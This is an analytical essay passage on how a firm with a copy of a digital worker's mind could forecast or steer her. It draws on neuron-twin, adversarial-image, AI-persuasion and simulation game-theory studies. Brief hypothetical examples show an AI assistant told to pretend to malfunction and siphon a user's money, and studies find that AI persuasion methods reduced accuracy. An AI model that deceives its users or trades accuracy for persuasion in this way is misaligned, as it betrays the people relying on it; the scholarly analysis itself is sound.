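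Twins are harder to build for visual areas further from the eye. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) modeled two areas of the macaque brain. Their twins predicted 98% of the recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex well enough for further analysis, but only 52% of those in V4, an area that responds to more complex shapes and textures. Karantzas and colleagues add that earlier studies confirmed that the images a twin ranks as most exciting do drive real neurons strongly in both mice and macaques. It is less clear whether twins can find images that suppress a neuron. For the many neurons that are nearly silent most of the time, these twins could not identify the image that produced the weakest response.

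Ada's choice about a salary depends on far more of her mind than a few neurons near the eye. If the firm had to build a twin of her from recordings, the drop from 98% to 52% in one short stretch of the visual system would be a bad sign. But a firm with an actual copy already has all the parts, so it does not need to learn a model of each one. The mouse experiments also took place a day apart, so they provide little evidence about a month-old copy.

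In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied very simple choices rather than neurons. They collected 116,715 judgments from 246 people about images of handwritten digits that some people read as one number and some as another, and tuned a separate network to each person. On ambiguous digits, each person's network predicted that person's answers about 5% more accurately than a network tuned to the whole group. Accuracy improved for 241 people and got slightly worse for the other five.

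They then recruited 18 people and tried to use the personal networks to steer them. After each person had judged 500 images, the researchers designed new images for pairs of participants, intending one person to see, say, a 3 and the other a 7. Compared with the first-round images, the personalized images raised the share of trials on which the pair split between the two digits by only about 3%. Among the trials on which they did split, the share in which each person chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12%.

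Both people see the same image, and an image that looks more like a 3 to everyone cannot push them in opposite directions, so the improvement must come from what the networks had learned about the individuals. Wei and colleagues therefore provide the most direct evidence here that a model of a particular person can help steer that person. But the sample was small, and the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous images. Ada also has strong reasons to care whether she signs, unlike someone judging whether a smudge is a 3 or a 7.

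### How steering weakens between unlike minds

Researchers have long known that a picture altered to fool one image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, often fools others, even those with a different design or different training data. They start with a picture that the network labels correctly and use the network itself to find small pixel changes that change its label. To a person the picture looks the same, perhaps with a little noise. The usual explanation is that networks trained on similar tasks come to rely on similar patterns, including faint ones that people hardly notice.

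Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such changes also affect people. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, for example an omelet. The researchers had altered one version to look more like a cat to networks and the other to look more like a truck. They asked participants which version looked more like a cat and let them look for as long as they wanted. When the changes were as small as 2 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness, people chose the version the networks favored 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had played no part in designing the changes chose it 85.3% of the time.

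Surprisingly, people responded to changes that look like noise. The effect was statistically reliable in several experiments, but tiny. Images that had a stronger effect on an unfamiliar network tended to have a stronger effect on people too, but the correlation was only 0.18 in this experiment. If a pitch's success on a stand-in had the same correlation with its success on Ada, the pitch that did best on the stand-in out of 100 would work on Ada about 35% of the time, hardly better than a random pitch. This comparison is rough, partly because noise in people's answers makes the correlation look weaker than it is.

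Part of the gap between people and networks arises because people sometimes don't pay attention and guess. Veerabadran and colleagues think it matters more that people learn from a much richer world than a collection of photographs, use their eyes for many purposes besides labeling, and see objects in three dimensions. In *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review of how well these networks match the brain, Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues (2023) likewise report that people and networks make mistakes on different images, and that networks rely more on texture.

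Changes designed on a stand-in can steer people much better when the stand-in resembles them more closely. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to choose between images altered using two kinds of network, people reliably preferred those from the network that relied more on shape, as human vision does. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports a much larger effect. Small changes designed on ordinary networks barely affected people's judgments, but fairly small changes designed on networks trained to resist such changes led people to name a different category about 90% of the time. These changes were larger than the ones that produced the 52% figure, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the study's comparison with ordinary networks suggests that earlier changes transferred weakly to people partly because the stand-ins were poor,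 and that people are easier to steer than the earlier results implied.

The same question arises for language models. Researchers have used the parameters of openly available models to find attacks that also worked, though not reliably, on deployed models whose parameters are secret.

Ada and her copy started out identical, so on this evidence, inputs should transfer between them better than between two separately trained networks, at least soon after the copying. How fast this transfer fades probably depends on the input. If the firm finds that Ada responds to hints about her month without power, the finding should stay useful as long as that memory troubles her. An odd run of words that works only because of the precise state of a few connections could stop working after a single conversation. This is a guess, because no study described here has tested inputs on both a mind and an older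 copy of it.

### Whether it helps to know the individual

Studies of AI persuasion give some idea of how much it helps to know who you are talking to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

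The researchers tried three ways of tailoring the conversation to the person. In the first, they gave the model the person's initial opinion and written explanation of it. In the second, they also trained the model on data that included people's age, gender, politics and other details. In the third, which is the most like testing on a stand-in, a separate program used all this information to predict which of several replies would most change the person's mind, and the model sent that reply. On average, personalization increased the effect of a conversation by 0.43 points, and no method added more than a point in any experiment.

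Selecting replies without using personal information helped more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a program on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program picked the one with the highest predicted effect. With openly available models, this added 2.32 points of opinion change. It raised one small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with one version of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

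With the most advanced commercial models, the same method added only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may write replies so similar that choosing the best one makes little difference. That fits the formula for Ada's pitches, in which the gain is proportional to the spread in success rates. Even with a perfect copy of Ada, someone would gain almost nothing from testing a hundred nearly identical pitches.

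The most effective instruction in these experiments was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, even though the program that picked replies was not set up to prefer false ones. The firm's search could likewise move from persuasion to manipulation, since keeping whatever works does not limit it to persuasion.

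An earlier experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit from personal information. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated social and political questions with either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant moved toward the opponent's view were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without it. Human debaters who had the information did no better than those without it.

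Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with the personal information than without it. They withdrew that claim in September 2026 because they had made a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). They now estimate that the information raised the odds by 48.7%, with a range of uncertainty from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. Each condition included only 50 debates per group of topics, so the results are compatible with a large benefit from personalization or with none.

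Newer work suggests that AI systems can be very persuasive without any special knowledge of the person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other skilled persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, and more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. The paper attributes this mainly to how quickly the systems can produce information. Coached experts could match an AI system that was limited to human speed and human-length messages. A firm could use this advantage on Ada without having seen her file.

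Personal information may matter more for advice than for political argument. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), AI advice that drew on a person's own context changed people's decisions, while adapting only the style of the advice had no detectable effect on how they saw the AI. People who received the context-based advice rated the AI's influence on them higher (an average of 5.20 compared with 4.46), so they were at least partly aware of it. They did not clearly find the AI more likeable, intelligent or trustworthy. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who repeatedly asked an AI for relationship advice. Many of their attitudes changed whether or not the AI personalized its answers, but there were also signs that personalization affected how receptive they were to advice and what they shared about themselves.

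Taken at face value, these studies favor the skeptic. If knowing the individual adds half a point to a shift of around ten points, then most of the firm's power to persuade Ada comes from having a good AI system, and a copy of her adds little.

But the persuaders in these studies knew very little about the people they were trying to persuade. Six demographic facts, or an opinion with a short explanation, are about as informative as the thin profiles that did so badly at predicting individuals. Political opinions may also be a poor guide to the steering version of Ada's story, because facts about an issue bear on everyone's opinion of it, whereas a hint about a month without power would mean nothing to most people. The firm can also try a message on the copy and watch it react. In most of these studies, the AI used personal information to write a message without testing it first, and even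 the program that picked replies for particular people relied on a prediction rather than an observed reaction.

The small effect of personalization shows that a little information about a person adds little persuasive force, but it doesn't show whether information about the rest of her mind would add much more. Wei's experiment gives some reason to think it could, because networks tuned to individuals captured exploitable differences after only a few hundred judgments from each person.

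### An experiment with swapped messages

Researchers could measure how much a copy adds by comparing pitches chosen using a person's own copy with pitches chosen for someone else. They would need many consenting digital minds, each with a copy. They would write one batch of pitches for a choice with real money at stake, test the batch on every copy, and then send each original one of four pitches: one chosen at random, the one that did best across all the copies, the one that did best on another participant's copy, or the one that did best on the original's own copy.

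The pitch that did best across all the copies would show how much the firm could gain from testing without a copy of the person it wanted to steer. If the pitch chosen on Ada's own copy worked no better on her than this one, the firm would not need her copy to steer her. If the pitch chosen on her copy worked much better than the general one, and a pitch chosen on a stranger's copy did not, her copy would give the firm leverage it could not get by studying other people.

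Each original should receive only one pitch, so the experiment needs many participants. To distinguish reliably between success rates of 43% and 55%, the researchers would need roughly 270 originals in each group. They would also need to send some pitches a day after the copying and others a month after. The pitches should include some that did well on the copy, some that did moderately and some that did badly, to check whether the correlation holds among those that did well.

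Sorting the winning pitches by how they work would be useful. Some would be good reasons to accept, some would play on a fear or a memory, and others would be strings of words with no obvious meaning. A good reason would probably work on the original but also on most other minds, so the copy would add little. The strings might be specific to one mind but stop working soon after the copying. The pitches that play on a fear or a memory are the most worrying for Ada because they could be specific to her and keep working for a long time.

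Researchers could try a version of this with human volunteers now, using surrogate models in place of copies. They could fit a model to each volunteer's past choices, use it to select a message for that person, and send half the volunteers a message selected for somebody else instead. If the matched messages worked no better than the mismatched ones, the result would be hard to interpret, because the surrogates might just be inaccurate. A clear advantage for the matched messages would be more informative, because a recent, exact copy should do at least as well as a surrogate.

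## What a negotiator gains by simulating the other side

A firm with a copy of Ada can also profit by forecasting her choices without steering them, as it does in the bargaining version. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, gives a way to work out how much the forecast is worth and who loses by it. Both depend heavily on whether Ada knows that somebody might be forecasting her.

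### Ada's wage

Suppose Ada's work is worth 100 to the firm and her wage floor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The firm makes one final offer, and she accepts if it is at least her floor. A wage exactly at her floor leaves her no better off than refusing the job, so her gain from a deal is the wage minus the floor.

Without a copy, the firm has to guess Ada's floor. An offer of *w* has a *w*% chance of being accepted and leaves the firm 100 − *w* if it is, so the firm's expected gain is *w*(100 − *w*)/100. This is highest at an offer of 50, which succeeds half the time and gives the firm 25 on average. When Ada accepts that offer, her floor is between 0 and 50, so she gains 25 on average. Since she accepts half the time, her expected gain is 12.5.

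With a perfect copy, the firm offers exactly Ada's floor. She always accepts but gains nothing, while the firm's expected gain rises by 25 to 50. Half of that increase comes from new deals, because the firm now also hires her when her floor is above 50. The other half is what Ada would have expected to gain without the copy. The total expected gain for both sides rises from 37.5 to 50.

The effect on Ada varies widely around the average, depending on her floor. If her floor is 20, she gets 20 instead of 50, so she loses 30. If her floor is 70, she would have turned down 50 and gone without the job. Now she gets the job at 70, which is worth the same to her as not taking it, so she loses nothing. If harm is measured against how she would otherwise have fared, there is no harm to her pay in this second case.

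A less accurate forecast can even help Ada. Suppose the firm can ask the copy only whether it would take 50. If the copy says yes, the firm's best offer to Ada is still 50. If the copy says no, her floor is between 50 and 100, and the firm's best offer is 75. Nobody does worse than without the copy, and if Ada's floor is 60, she gets the job at 75 when she would have refused an offer of 50. With a second question, the firm can tell which quarter of the range her floor is in. If it is in the lowest quarter, the firm offers her 25 instead of 50.

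| What the firm learns from the copy | Firm's expected gain | Ada's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Which half her floor is in | 31.3 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Which quarter | 39.1 | 10.2 | 49.2 |
| Which eighth | 44.1 | 5.7 | 49.8 |
| Her exact floor | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The firm's advantage also depends on its power to make a final offer. If Ada could make a counteroffer and wait, knowing her floor would be less useful to the firm.

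So far, Ada's floor has been the wage at which the job becomes worth taking, but it can be higher. Suppose the job would leave her better off at any wage above 40, but she would turn down anything below 80. If the firm can't predict this, it offers 50, she refuses, and neither gets anything. A firm with a copy of her sees that she would refuse anything less than 80. Since paying 80 still leaves the firm 20, it pays 80, and she gains 40.

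Ada's stubbornness helps her here because the firm can see that she isn't bluffing. But she would lose the job by being stubborn if her work were worth only 70 to the firm. She would also lose it if she had become stubborn last week and the copy were a month old, because the firm would offer 40 and she would refuse.

### Games in which one side can look

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when one player can pay to learn the other's choice before making her own. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in an account that earns no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has told it to defect, it pretends to malfunction and siphons off all $150,000. Alice expects to lose her savings, so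 she turns down the offer, and neither side makes anything.

Bobble then shows Alice part of the assistant's code. For $7,000, she can hire a programmer to run it in isolation and find out what it will do. If she always checked, Bobble would always cooperate, but she would waste $7,000 each time. If she stopped checking, Bobble would defect.

The game therefore has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing alone) in which both sides act partly at random. Bobble's assistant defects 7% of the time. Alice checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. With these figures, neither side prefers one of its options to the other:

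- If Alice trusts blindly, she makes 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 on average.
- If she checks, she avoids the loss but pays the programmer, and makes 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250.
- If Bobble cooperates, it makes $25,000.
- If Bobble defects, it makes $150,000 in the one case in six when Alice doesn't check, which is also $25,000 on average.

Both do better than when Alice walked away. She could still walk away, though, since she has no reason to pay for a check if she expects Bobble to defect most of the time. Lowering the price of a check doesn't make her check more often. At $3,500, the assistant would defect 3.5% of the time, and Alice would still check five times out of six, because Bobble's incentives haven't changed.

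Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other. Except in some games with exact ties, an outcome that both players prefer becomes possible if simulating the untrusted player takes few enough resources. This could apply to Ada if the firm feared that she would leave as soon as it had trained her. The firm could learn from a copy that she would stay, and might then offer her a job that it would otherwise have been afraid to offer.

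In a zero-sum game, by contrast, whatever one player wins the other loses, so simulation never helps the simulated player, however much the simulation costs. Suppose two people each pick a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, the second pays the first a dollar, and otherwise the first pays the second a dollar. The second player can win 80 cents a round on average by picking at random. If the first player can see the pick in advance for free, the second loses a dollar every round. Haggling over Ada's salary is close to zero-sum once both sides are sure they will reach a deal, since every extra dollar for her comes from the firm.

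Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another of the paper's examples, one person invites another to join a startup that would earn each of them 100. The partner keeps her share in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means jail, so the inviter has no reason to guess. If he can easily simulate her choosing the password, he will take the money, ending up with 200 and leaving her with −10. She expects this and refuses to join, so neither earns the 100.

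The simulator can also be the only one who loses. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which one player chooses up or down, and the other, whom the first may simulate, chooses left or right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is the simulator's payoff. The other player does better with left whatever the simulator does, so the simulator expects left and chooses down, which gives 2 to the simulator and 1 to the other player. But if the simulator is certain to see the other player's choice before moving, the other player can choose right. The simulator's best reply is then up, which gives 1 to the simulator and 2 to the other player. The stubborn Ada benefits in the same way, because a firm that can see what she will do has to adjust to it.

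### Private dice

In those games, simulation reveals the other player's exact move, even if it was chosen at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) calls this pure-strategy simulation and compares it with a weaker kind, mixed-strategy simulation, which reveals only the odds of each move. For example, if a robot plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing each move with a probability of one in three, pure-strategy simulation shows which move is coming, so the simulator wins every round. Mixed-strategy simulation doesn't help, because it shows only that each move is equally likely.

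Whether a copy of Ada could predict her exact choice or only the odds would depend on where her randomness comes from. Ordinary software produces "random" numbers by applying a formula to a stored starting value. If the copied file includes that value, the copy can reproduce Ada's next random choice until one of them has drawn more numbers than the other. If her randomness comes from something physical, such as electrical noise in her hardware, the copy can show only the odds of each choice.

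Private randomness solves the password problem. If the partner picks her password at random, the inviter can't learn it by simulating her, so the startup goes ahead.

Simulation can lose its benefit in a trust game if the other side can randomize its behavior. In a 2025 paper's example, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, each side makes $20,000. If it defects, it steals her $100,000. She can pay $2,000 to learn the odds that it will cooperate. If Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates, he would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still lend it the money. The same reasoning leads him to 98%, then 97%, and so on.

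At 85%, Alice makes $2,000 on average, just enough to cover the cost of checking. But she has already paid for the check by the time she decides whether to lend, so Bob can go down to about 83%, where lending gives her nothing on average. Checking then doesn't pay for itself, so she stops doing it. Bob then has no reason to cooperate, and she walks away, as she would have if nobody could simulate anyone.

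Alice can get the benefit back if she has a safer way to lend. Suppose she can restrict what the robot can reach, so that each side makes $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and the robot can steal only $25,000 if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice does better with this restricted loan, and Bob earns less. So Bob usually sets the rate at about 88%, where a full loan still gives Alice nearly $6,000 on average, more than the cost of checking. Bob sometimes sends a robot that always defects, and Alice sometimes makes the restricted loan without checking, but both still gain if checking is cheap enough.

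Kovařík and colleagues also prove that learning only the odds can't create an outcome better for both players if the simulated player sees the other's move before answering and never gives an answer that is worse for both than some alternative. Ada meets the first condition, since she sees the firm's offer before she answers. But if she is stubborn, the theorem doesn't cover her, because she refuses offers that would have left both her and the firm better off.

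Rolling dice is a poor defense against a firm that uses a copy of a worker's mind in wage negotiations. Suppose Ada's work is worth 100 to the firm and she would benefit from the job at any wage above zero. A firm with a perfect copy of her would offer almost nothing. She could let private dice decide, with a chance of accepting that rises with the wage, so that she accepts 50 half the time and 70 seven times out of ten. The firm's best offer would then be 50, and each side would gain 25 on average. Ada would do better than with almost nothing, but half the time she would lose a job she wanted. If she instead refused anything below 80, she would get 80. Dice work well in games like rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent wants to predict her move, but here the firm wants to know what she will accept.

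### The advantages of being readable

The philosopher David Gauthier argued, long before anyone wrote about simulation games, that people can benefit from letting others see what kind of person they are. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two kinds of people in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player always gains more by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A "straightforward maximizer" always betrays. A "constrained maximizer" cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even though she could gain more by betraying them. If people can recognize each other's dispositions, only constrained maximizers get to cooperate.

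Gauthier thought people were translucent, meaning others can read them fairly well but not perfectly. To see how much this matters, suppose players get 3 for betraying a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual betrayal and 0 for cooperating with a betrayer. Half the population are constrained maximizers, who cooperate only with people they take to be cooperators, and half are straightforward maximizers, who always betray. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other and cooperate 90% of the time. If straightforward maximizers fool constrained maximizers 20% of the time, constrained maximizers average 1.35 and straightforward maximizers 1.2. If they fool them 40% of the time, constrained maximizers do worse, averaging 1.25 to the straightforward maximizers' 1.4.

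Gauthier's argument has critics even when people can read one another well. Jordan Howard Sobel examined the argument for fully transparent people. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, worked out how translucent people must be for the argument to allow for accidental exploitation, and concluded that it still fails to show that constrained maximization is a rational strategic choice. In his view, the argument may apply only to one person who joins a population that follows simple rules, because other rational people would also be choosing their dispositions.

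The economist Robert Frank made a related argument about emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Someone who would feel guilty about cheating makes a safer business partner, and someone who would angrily sue over a small sum makes a worse target, even if suing costs more than it recovers. Both benefit only if others can see how they feel, and Frank thought signs such as blushing and tone of voice are useful because they are hard to fake.

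A copy would be much harder to fake than a blush. Gauthier and Frank describe people who benefit from showing their character, and Ada would like the firm to know that she keeps her promises. But her copy also reveals what she would settle for, which she would like to hide. Hanson's sealed safe, which lets out only a single bit, would allow her to show the firm that she keeps her promises without revealing the rest, whereas the stolen file gives the firm both pieces of information.

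The benefits are more evenly spread when both sides can simulate each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a program that Oesterheld designed earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates unconditionally with some small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it runs the other player's program and cooperates only if that program does. When two of these programs meet, each may run the other, which runs the first again, but eventually one of the runs cooperates unconditionally, and every program further up the chain then cooperates too. If the other program always betrays, this one cooperates with it only 5% of the time.

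Players may not need full information about each other to cooperate. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave programs only partial information about each other in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium.

### When Ada doesn't know

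In the simulation games, the simulated player knows that the other side can simulate her, but not whether it has done so this time. Ada doesn't know that the other side can simulate her. To see what difference this makes, suppose the simulated players in the 2023 games and the number-guessing game act as though nobody could simulate them. Each cell of the table gives the simulator's result first.

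| Game | No simulation | Simulation known to be possible | Secret simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bobble | $0, $0 | $16,250, $25,000 | −$7,000, $0 |
| Startup with a password | 100, 100 | No startup | 200, −10 |
| Up or down, left or right | 2, 1 | 1, 2 (if certain to look) | 2, 1 |
| Guessing a number from 1 to 10 | −$0.80, $0.80 | $1, −$1 | $1, −$1 |

Apart from the $7,000 check, the table ignores what it costs to simulate someone.

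Secrecy removes the benefit of simulation in the trust game. Bobble defects because it thinks Alice can't check. If she does check, she learns she should walk away, which she was going to do anyway. Bobble cooperates only if it believes Alice is likely enough to check. If she trusts it whenever she doesn't check, it must believe she checks at least five times out of six.

In the startup game, secrecy helps the thief because the partner joins thinking her money is safe, and then he takes it. In the up-or-down game, secrecy lets the simulator avoid the loss caused by the other player knowing about the simulation. So a copy-holder who wants to cooperate with the original has a reason to tell her about the copy, while one who wants to exploit her usually has a reason to keep it secret.

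*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two effects of testing an agent in a simulation it can't distinguish from reality. Testing can screen out bad agents: one that misbehaves 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of passing ten tests (0.8^10). It can also discipline an agent that would like to misbehave, because any situation might be a test it has to pass. A firm that tests a secret copy of Ada can still screen her but can't discipline her, because she has never considered that she might be under test.

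Markets for customer data are a closer parallel to Ada's salary. *Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information* (Taylor, 2004) models two firms that sell different products to the same people. Someone who values the first product highly probably values the second highly too, so the first firm can sell its list of buyers to the second, which charges those buyers more. The firms prefer to trade the list if customers don't expect it. The first firm may even set a high price to find out who will pay it.

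If customers do expect the sale, some refuse to pay the first firm's high price, even though they would otherwise be willing to, because paying it would mark them as big spenders. The list then becomes worthless, and the first firm has lost sales. Both firms would prefer that nobody could sell the list, and the first firm would like to promise customers that it won't. Taylor's motivating example was Amazon, which in September 2000 charged customers different prices for DVDs based on their past purchases. After complaints, it apologized and refunded 6,896 people.

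Ada is like the customers who don't expect the sale, but finding out about the copy would help her less than finding out about the sale would help them. They can keep their tastes off the list by not buying, while the copy already contains whatever Ada was like on the day somebody made it.

### Whether she has lost more than money

These games suggest that strategic independence, if it is more than being hard to predict, could mean being able to respond to the risk of being simulated. When Ada knows that the firm may simulate her, she loses some secrecy but can hold out for more, let dice decide, or refuse to deal with the firm. When the copy is secret, she also loses the chance to respond. A defender of distinct harm could say that this second loss is the harm, which would explain why we mind a secret copy more than an agreed test that reveals just as much.

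The skeptic can answer that the chance is worth only what Ada could have gained by using it. In the startup game, the partner ends up 110 worse off because she didn't know to protect herself. In the trust game, Alice's secrecy leaves Bobble no worse off than he would be with no simulation. Both results are better or worse bargains, and the skeptic's list already includes bad bargains.

The skeptic and the defender still disagree about the Ada whose floor is 70. She would have no job if the firm had no copy, so the secret copy leaves her no worse off. If the firm had told her before making the copy, she might have become someone who refuses anything below 80, and gained 10. The skeptic can call the missing 10 a benefit she never received, or a bad bargain if the firm owed her the warning. The defender has to say that she lost something else as well.

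Game theory can't settle whether secretly simulating Ada harms her when her salary stays the same, because a payoff can include anything a player cares about. If she hates the idea of strangers reading her mind, we can subtract 5 from her payoff whenever someone does it. Secret simulation would then lower her payoff, but only because we had already assumed that she objects to it.

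## Whether the original can protect itself

Suppose Ada learns that the firm has a copy of her. If she could make the copy useless with a week's work and a few thousand dollars, the firm has taken little that she can't get back. If she could do so only by giving up memories or convictions she values, she has lost more, and the loss looks less like a bad bargain. If she never learns about the copy, she can take only the precautions she would take against anybody.

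### Precautions and their costs

Ada's simplest precaution is to pay an agent 5% to negotiate her salary. If he gets the $100,000 that ordinary haggling would have produced, she keeps $95,000, which is $14,000 more than the firm's offer of $81,000. The firm has no copy of the agent, and a hint about a month without power would mean nothing to him. But he protects her only if he makes the decision himself. If she tells him to accept anything above $80,000, the firm can learn this by asking the copy what instructions it would give. She has to let him reject $81,000, and so risk losing a job she would have taken. Even an Ada who suspects nothing might hire an agent, if she hates haggling.

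Ada becomes less like the copy over time anyway, but she can speed this up by seeking experiences that change her answers. A rival job offer, for instance, would make the copy's wage floor out of date. Getting one takes a few interviews, and people look for rival offers even when they don't suspect anyone of copying them. A rival offer does much less to protect her from steering, because reminders of the month she spent switched off would still frighten her, and a fear like that may take years to fade.

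Because Ada is software, she might be able to remove the fear by deleting the memory or weakening her reaction to it. But the month may also have taught her to save money and to be kind to minds that can't pay for their computing time, and she could lose those lessons along with the fear. She also doesn't know which weakness the firm found. If it was her loyalty to her sister, she could make herself safe only by becoming less loyal.

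The option of changing herself gives the defender of distinct harm the most support. The skeptic can count the cost of precautions as a familiar harm, as the appeals court did in the Clemens case about hacked records. That works for an agent's fee, but less well if Ada has to become someone she doesn't want to be in order to stay safe. The skeptic could still answer that Ada suffers that harm only if she makes the change. If she doesn't, she still runs a risk.

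### Refusing threats in advance

A commitment to refuse threats changes less about the original. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a man with an embarrassing secret and a woman who is thinking of blackmailing him. If he refuses and exposes her, his secret comes out too and they both suffer, so once she has threatened him, he is better off paying. She knows this, so she has a reason to threaten him. She wouldn't if she were sure he would refuse.

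When the blackmailer has a copy, it matters whether the victim committed to refusing threats before or after the copying. If Ada committed before, the copy refuses too, and the firm learns from its tests that threatening her won't work. This protects her even if she never hears of the copy. If she commits afterward, the month-old copy still gives in, so the firm sends the threat, Ada refuses, and she suffers whatever the firm threatened to do. She could announce that she has changed, but the copy's behavior is evidence that she hasn't.

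Commitment has drawbacks even when it works. Suppose Ada loses 10 if she gives in to a threat and 50 if she refuses and the threat is carried out, and that everyone who gets the chance will threaten her if she would give in. Refusing is then the better policy only if fewer than one in five of those people would threaten her anyway. She also has to decide what counts as a threat. An offer of $81,000 isn't one, so the commitment won't help with her salary unless she extends it to hard bargains. She would then be the stubborn Ada, who sometimes gets a higher wage and sometimes loses the job.

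### Noticing that someone is steering her

Ada would need fewer of these precautions if she could tell when someone was steering her. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues proposed a way to detect steering from a record of a person's choices. They used two kinds of game that Dezfouli and colleagues had also used, a choice between two options and a test of self-control, and again a program steered the players. They fitted a very small neural network to the choices and looked for its fixed points, the levels of preference at which the network settles if the same thing keeps happening, such as the player choosing one option and getting no reward.

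In the first game, the program moved this no-reward fixed point from −0.24 to +1.11. If the figures are log-odds, as the units in the abstract suggest, that is like going from choosing an option 44% of the time to 75%. George and colleagues propose that an auditor calculate the fixed point for each user of a system and treat a value outside the normal range as evidence of manipulation.

They also claim that the threat to each person can be predicted before it begins. The correlation between people's starting points and their susceptibility was −0.60, which accounts for 36% of the variation in susceptibility. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic. If susceptibility means how far a person's fixed point moved, and the program pushes everyone to about the same place, the people who start furthest away will move furthest, whatever they are like. This alone would produce a slope of −1, and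 the reported slope is −0.86.

The abstract calls the method deployable but gives no false-alarm rate and mentions no test outside the two games. False alarms could easily outnumber the real cases. Suppose an audit covers 10,000 users, and someone is steering 50 of them. If the audit catches 40 of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other users, it produces about 540 flags, of which only about one in 13 is correct.

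Such an audit could help Ada if the firm steered hundreds of her small choices about shifts and bonuses. It couldn't detect manipulation by a single note sent the evening before she signs a contract, because one choice doesn't show a trend. The auditor would also have a surrogate model of Ada and a list of which users are easiest to steer, both of which would be useful to a manipulator.

Ada could test a single message the way the firm does. She could make an authorized copy of herself, show it the note without the remark about minds going offline, and see whether it still wanted to sign. But the copy might be a person with a claim to go on living, and someone could steal its file too. Waiting two days before signing anything would be simpler, and it would help even if Ada suspected nothing, unless the firm had also tested which messages still work on its copy after two days.

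### An offer to a predictable buyer

Some offers exploit only Ada's predictability. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes one. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not choose. The buyer and seller both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

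Suppose the firm is the seller and Ada the buyer. Whichever box she picks has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average. She would pay a dollar for it and lose 25 cents on average, so she should keep her money.

According to causal decision theory, probably the most popular account of rational choice among philosophers who discuss such cases, Ada should buy a box. The theory holds that an agent should consider only what her choice would cause, and Ada can't change what the firm did yesterday. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that the firm predicted she would take the first box, a 60% chance that it predicted the second, and a 10% chance that it predicted neither. The first box then has a 70% chance of being full, and the second has a 40% chance. The two probabilities always add up to at least 100%, because the firm fills at least one box whatever it predicts.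 So at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3, and buying it seems to gain her at least 50 cents on average.

As soon as she pays, she sees the deal as the firm does. Her choice is evidence about what the firm predicted, so she now thinks there is only a 25% chance her box is full.

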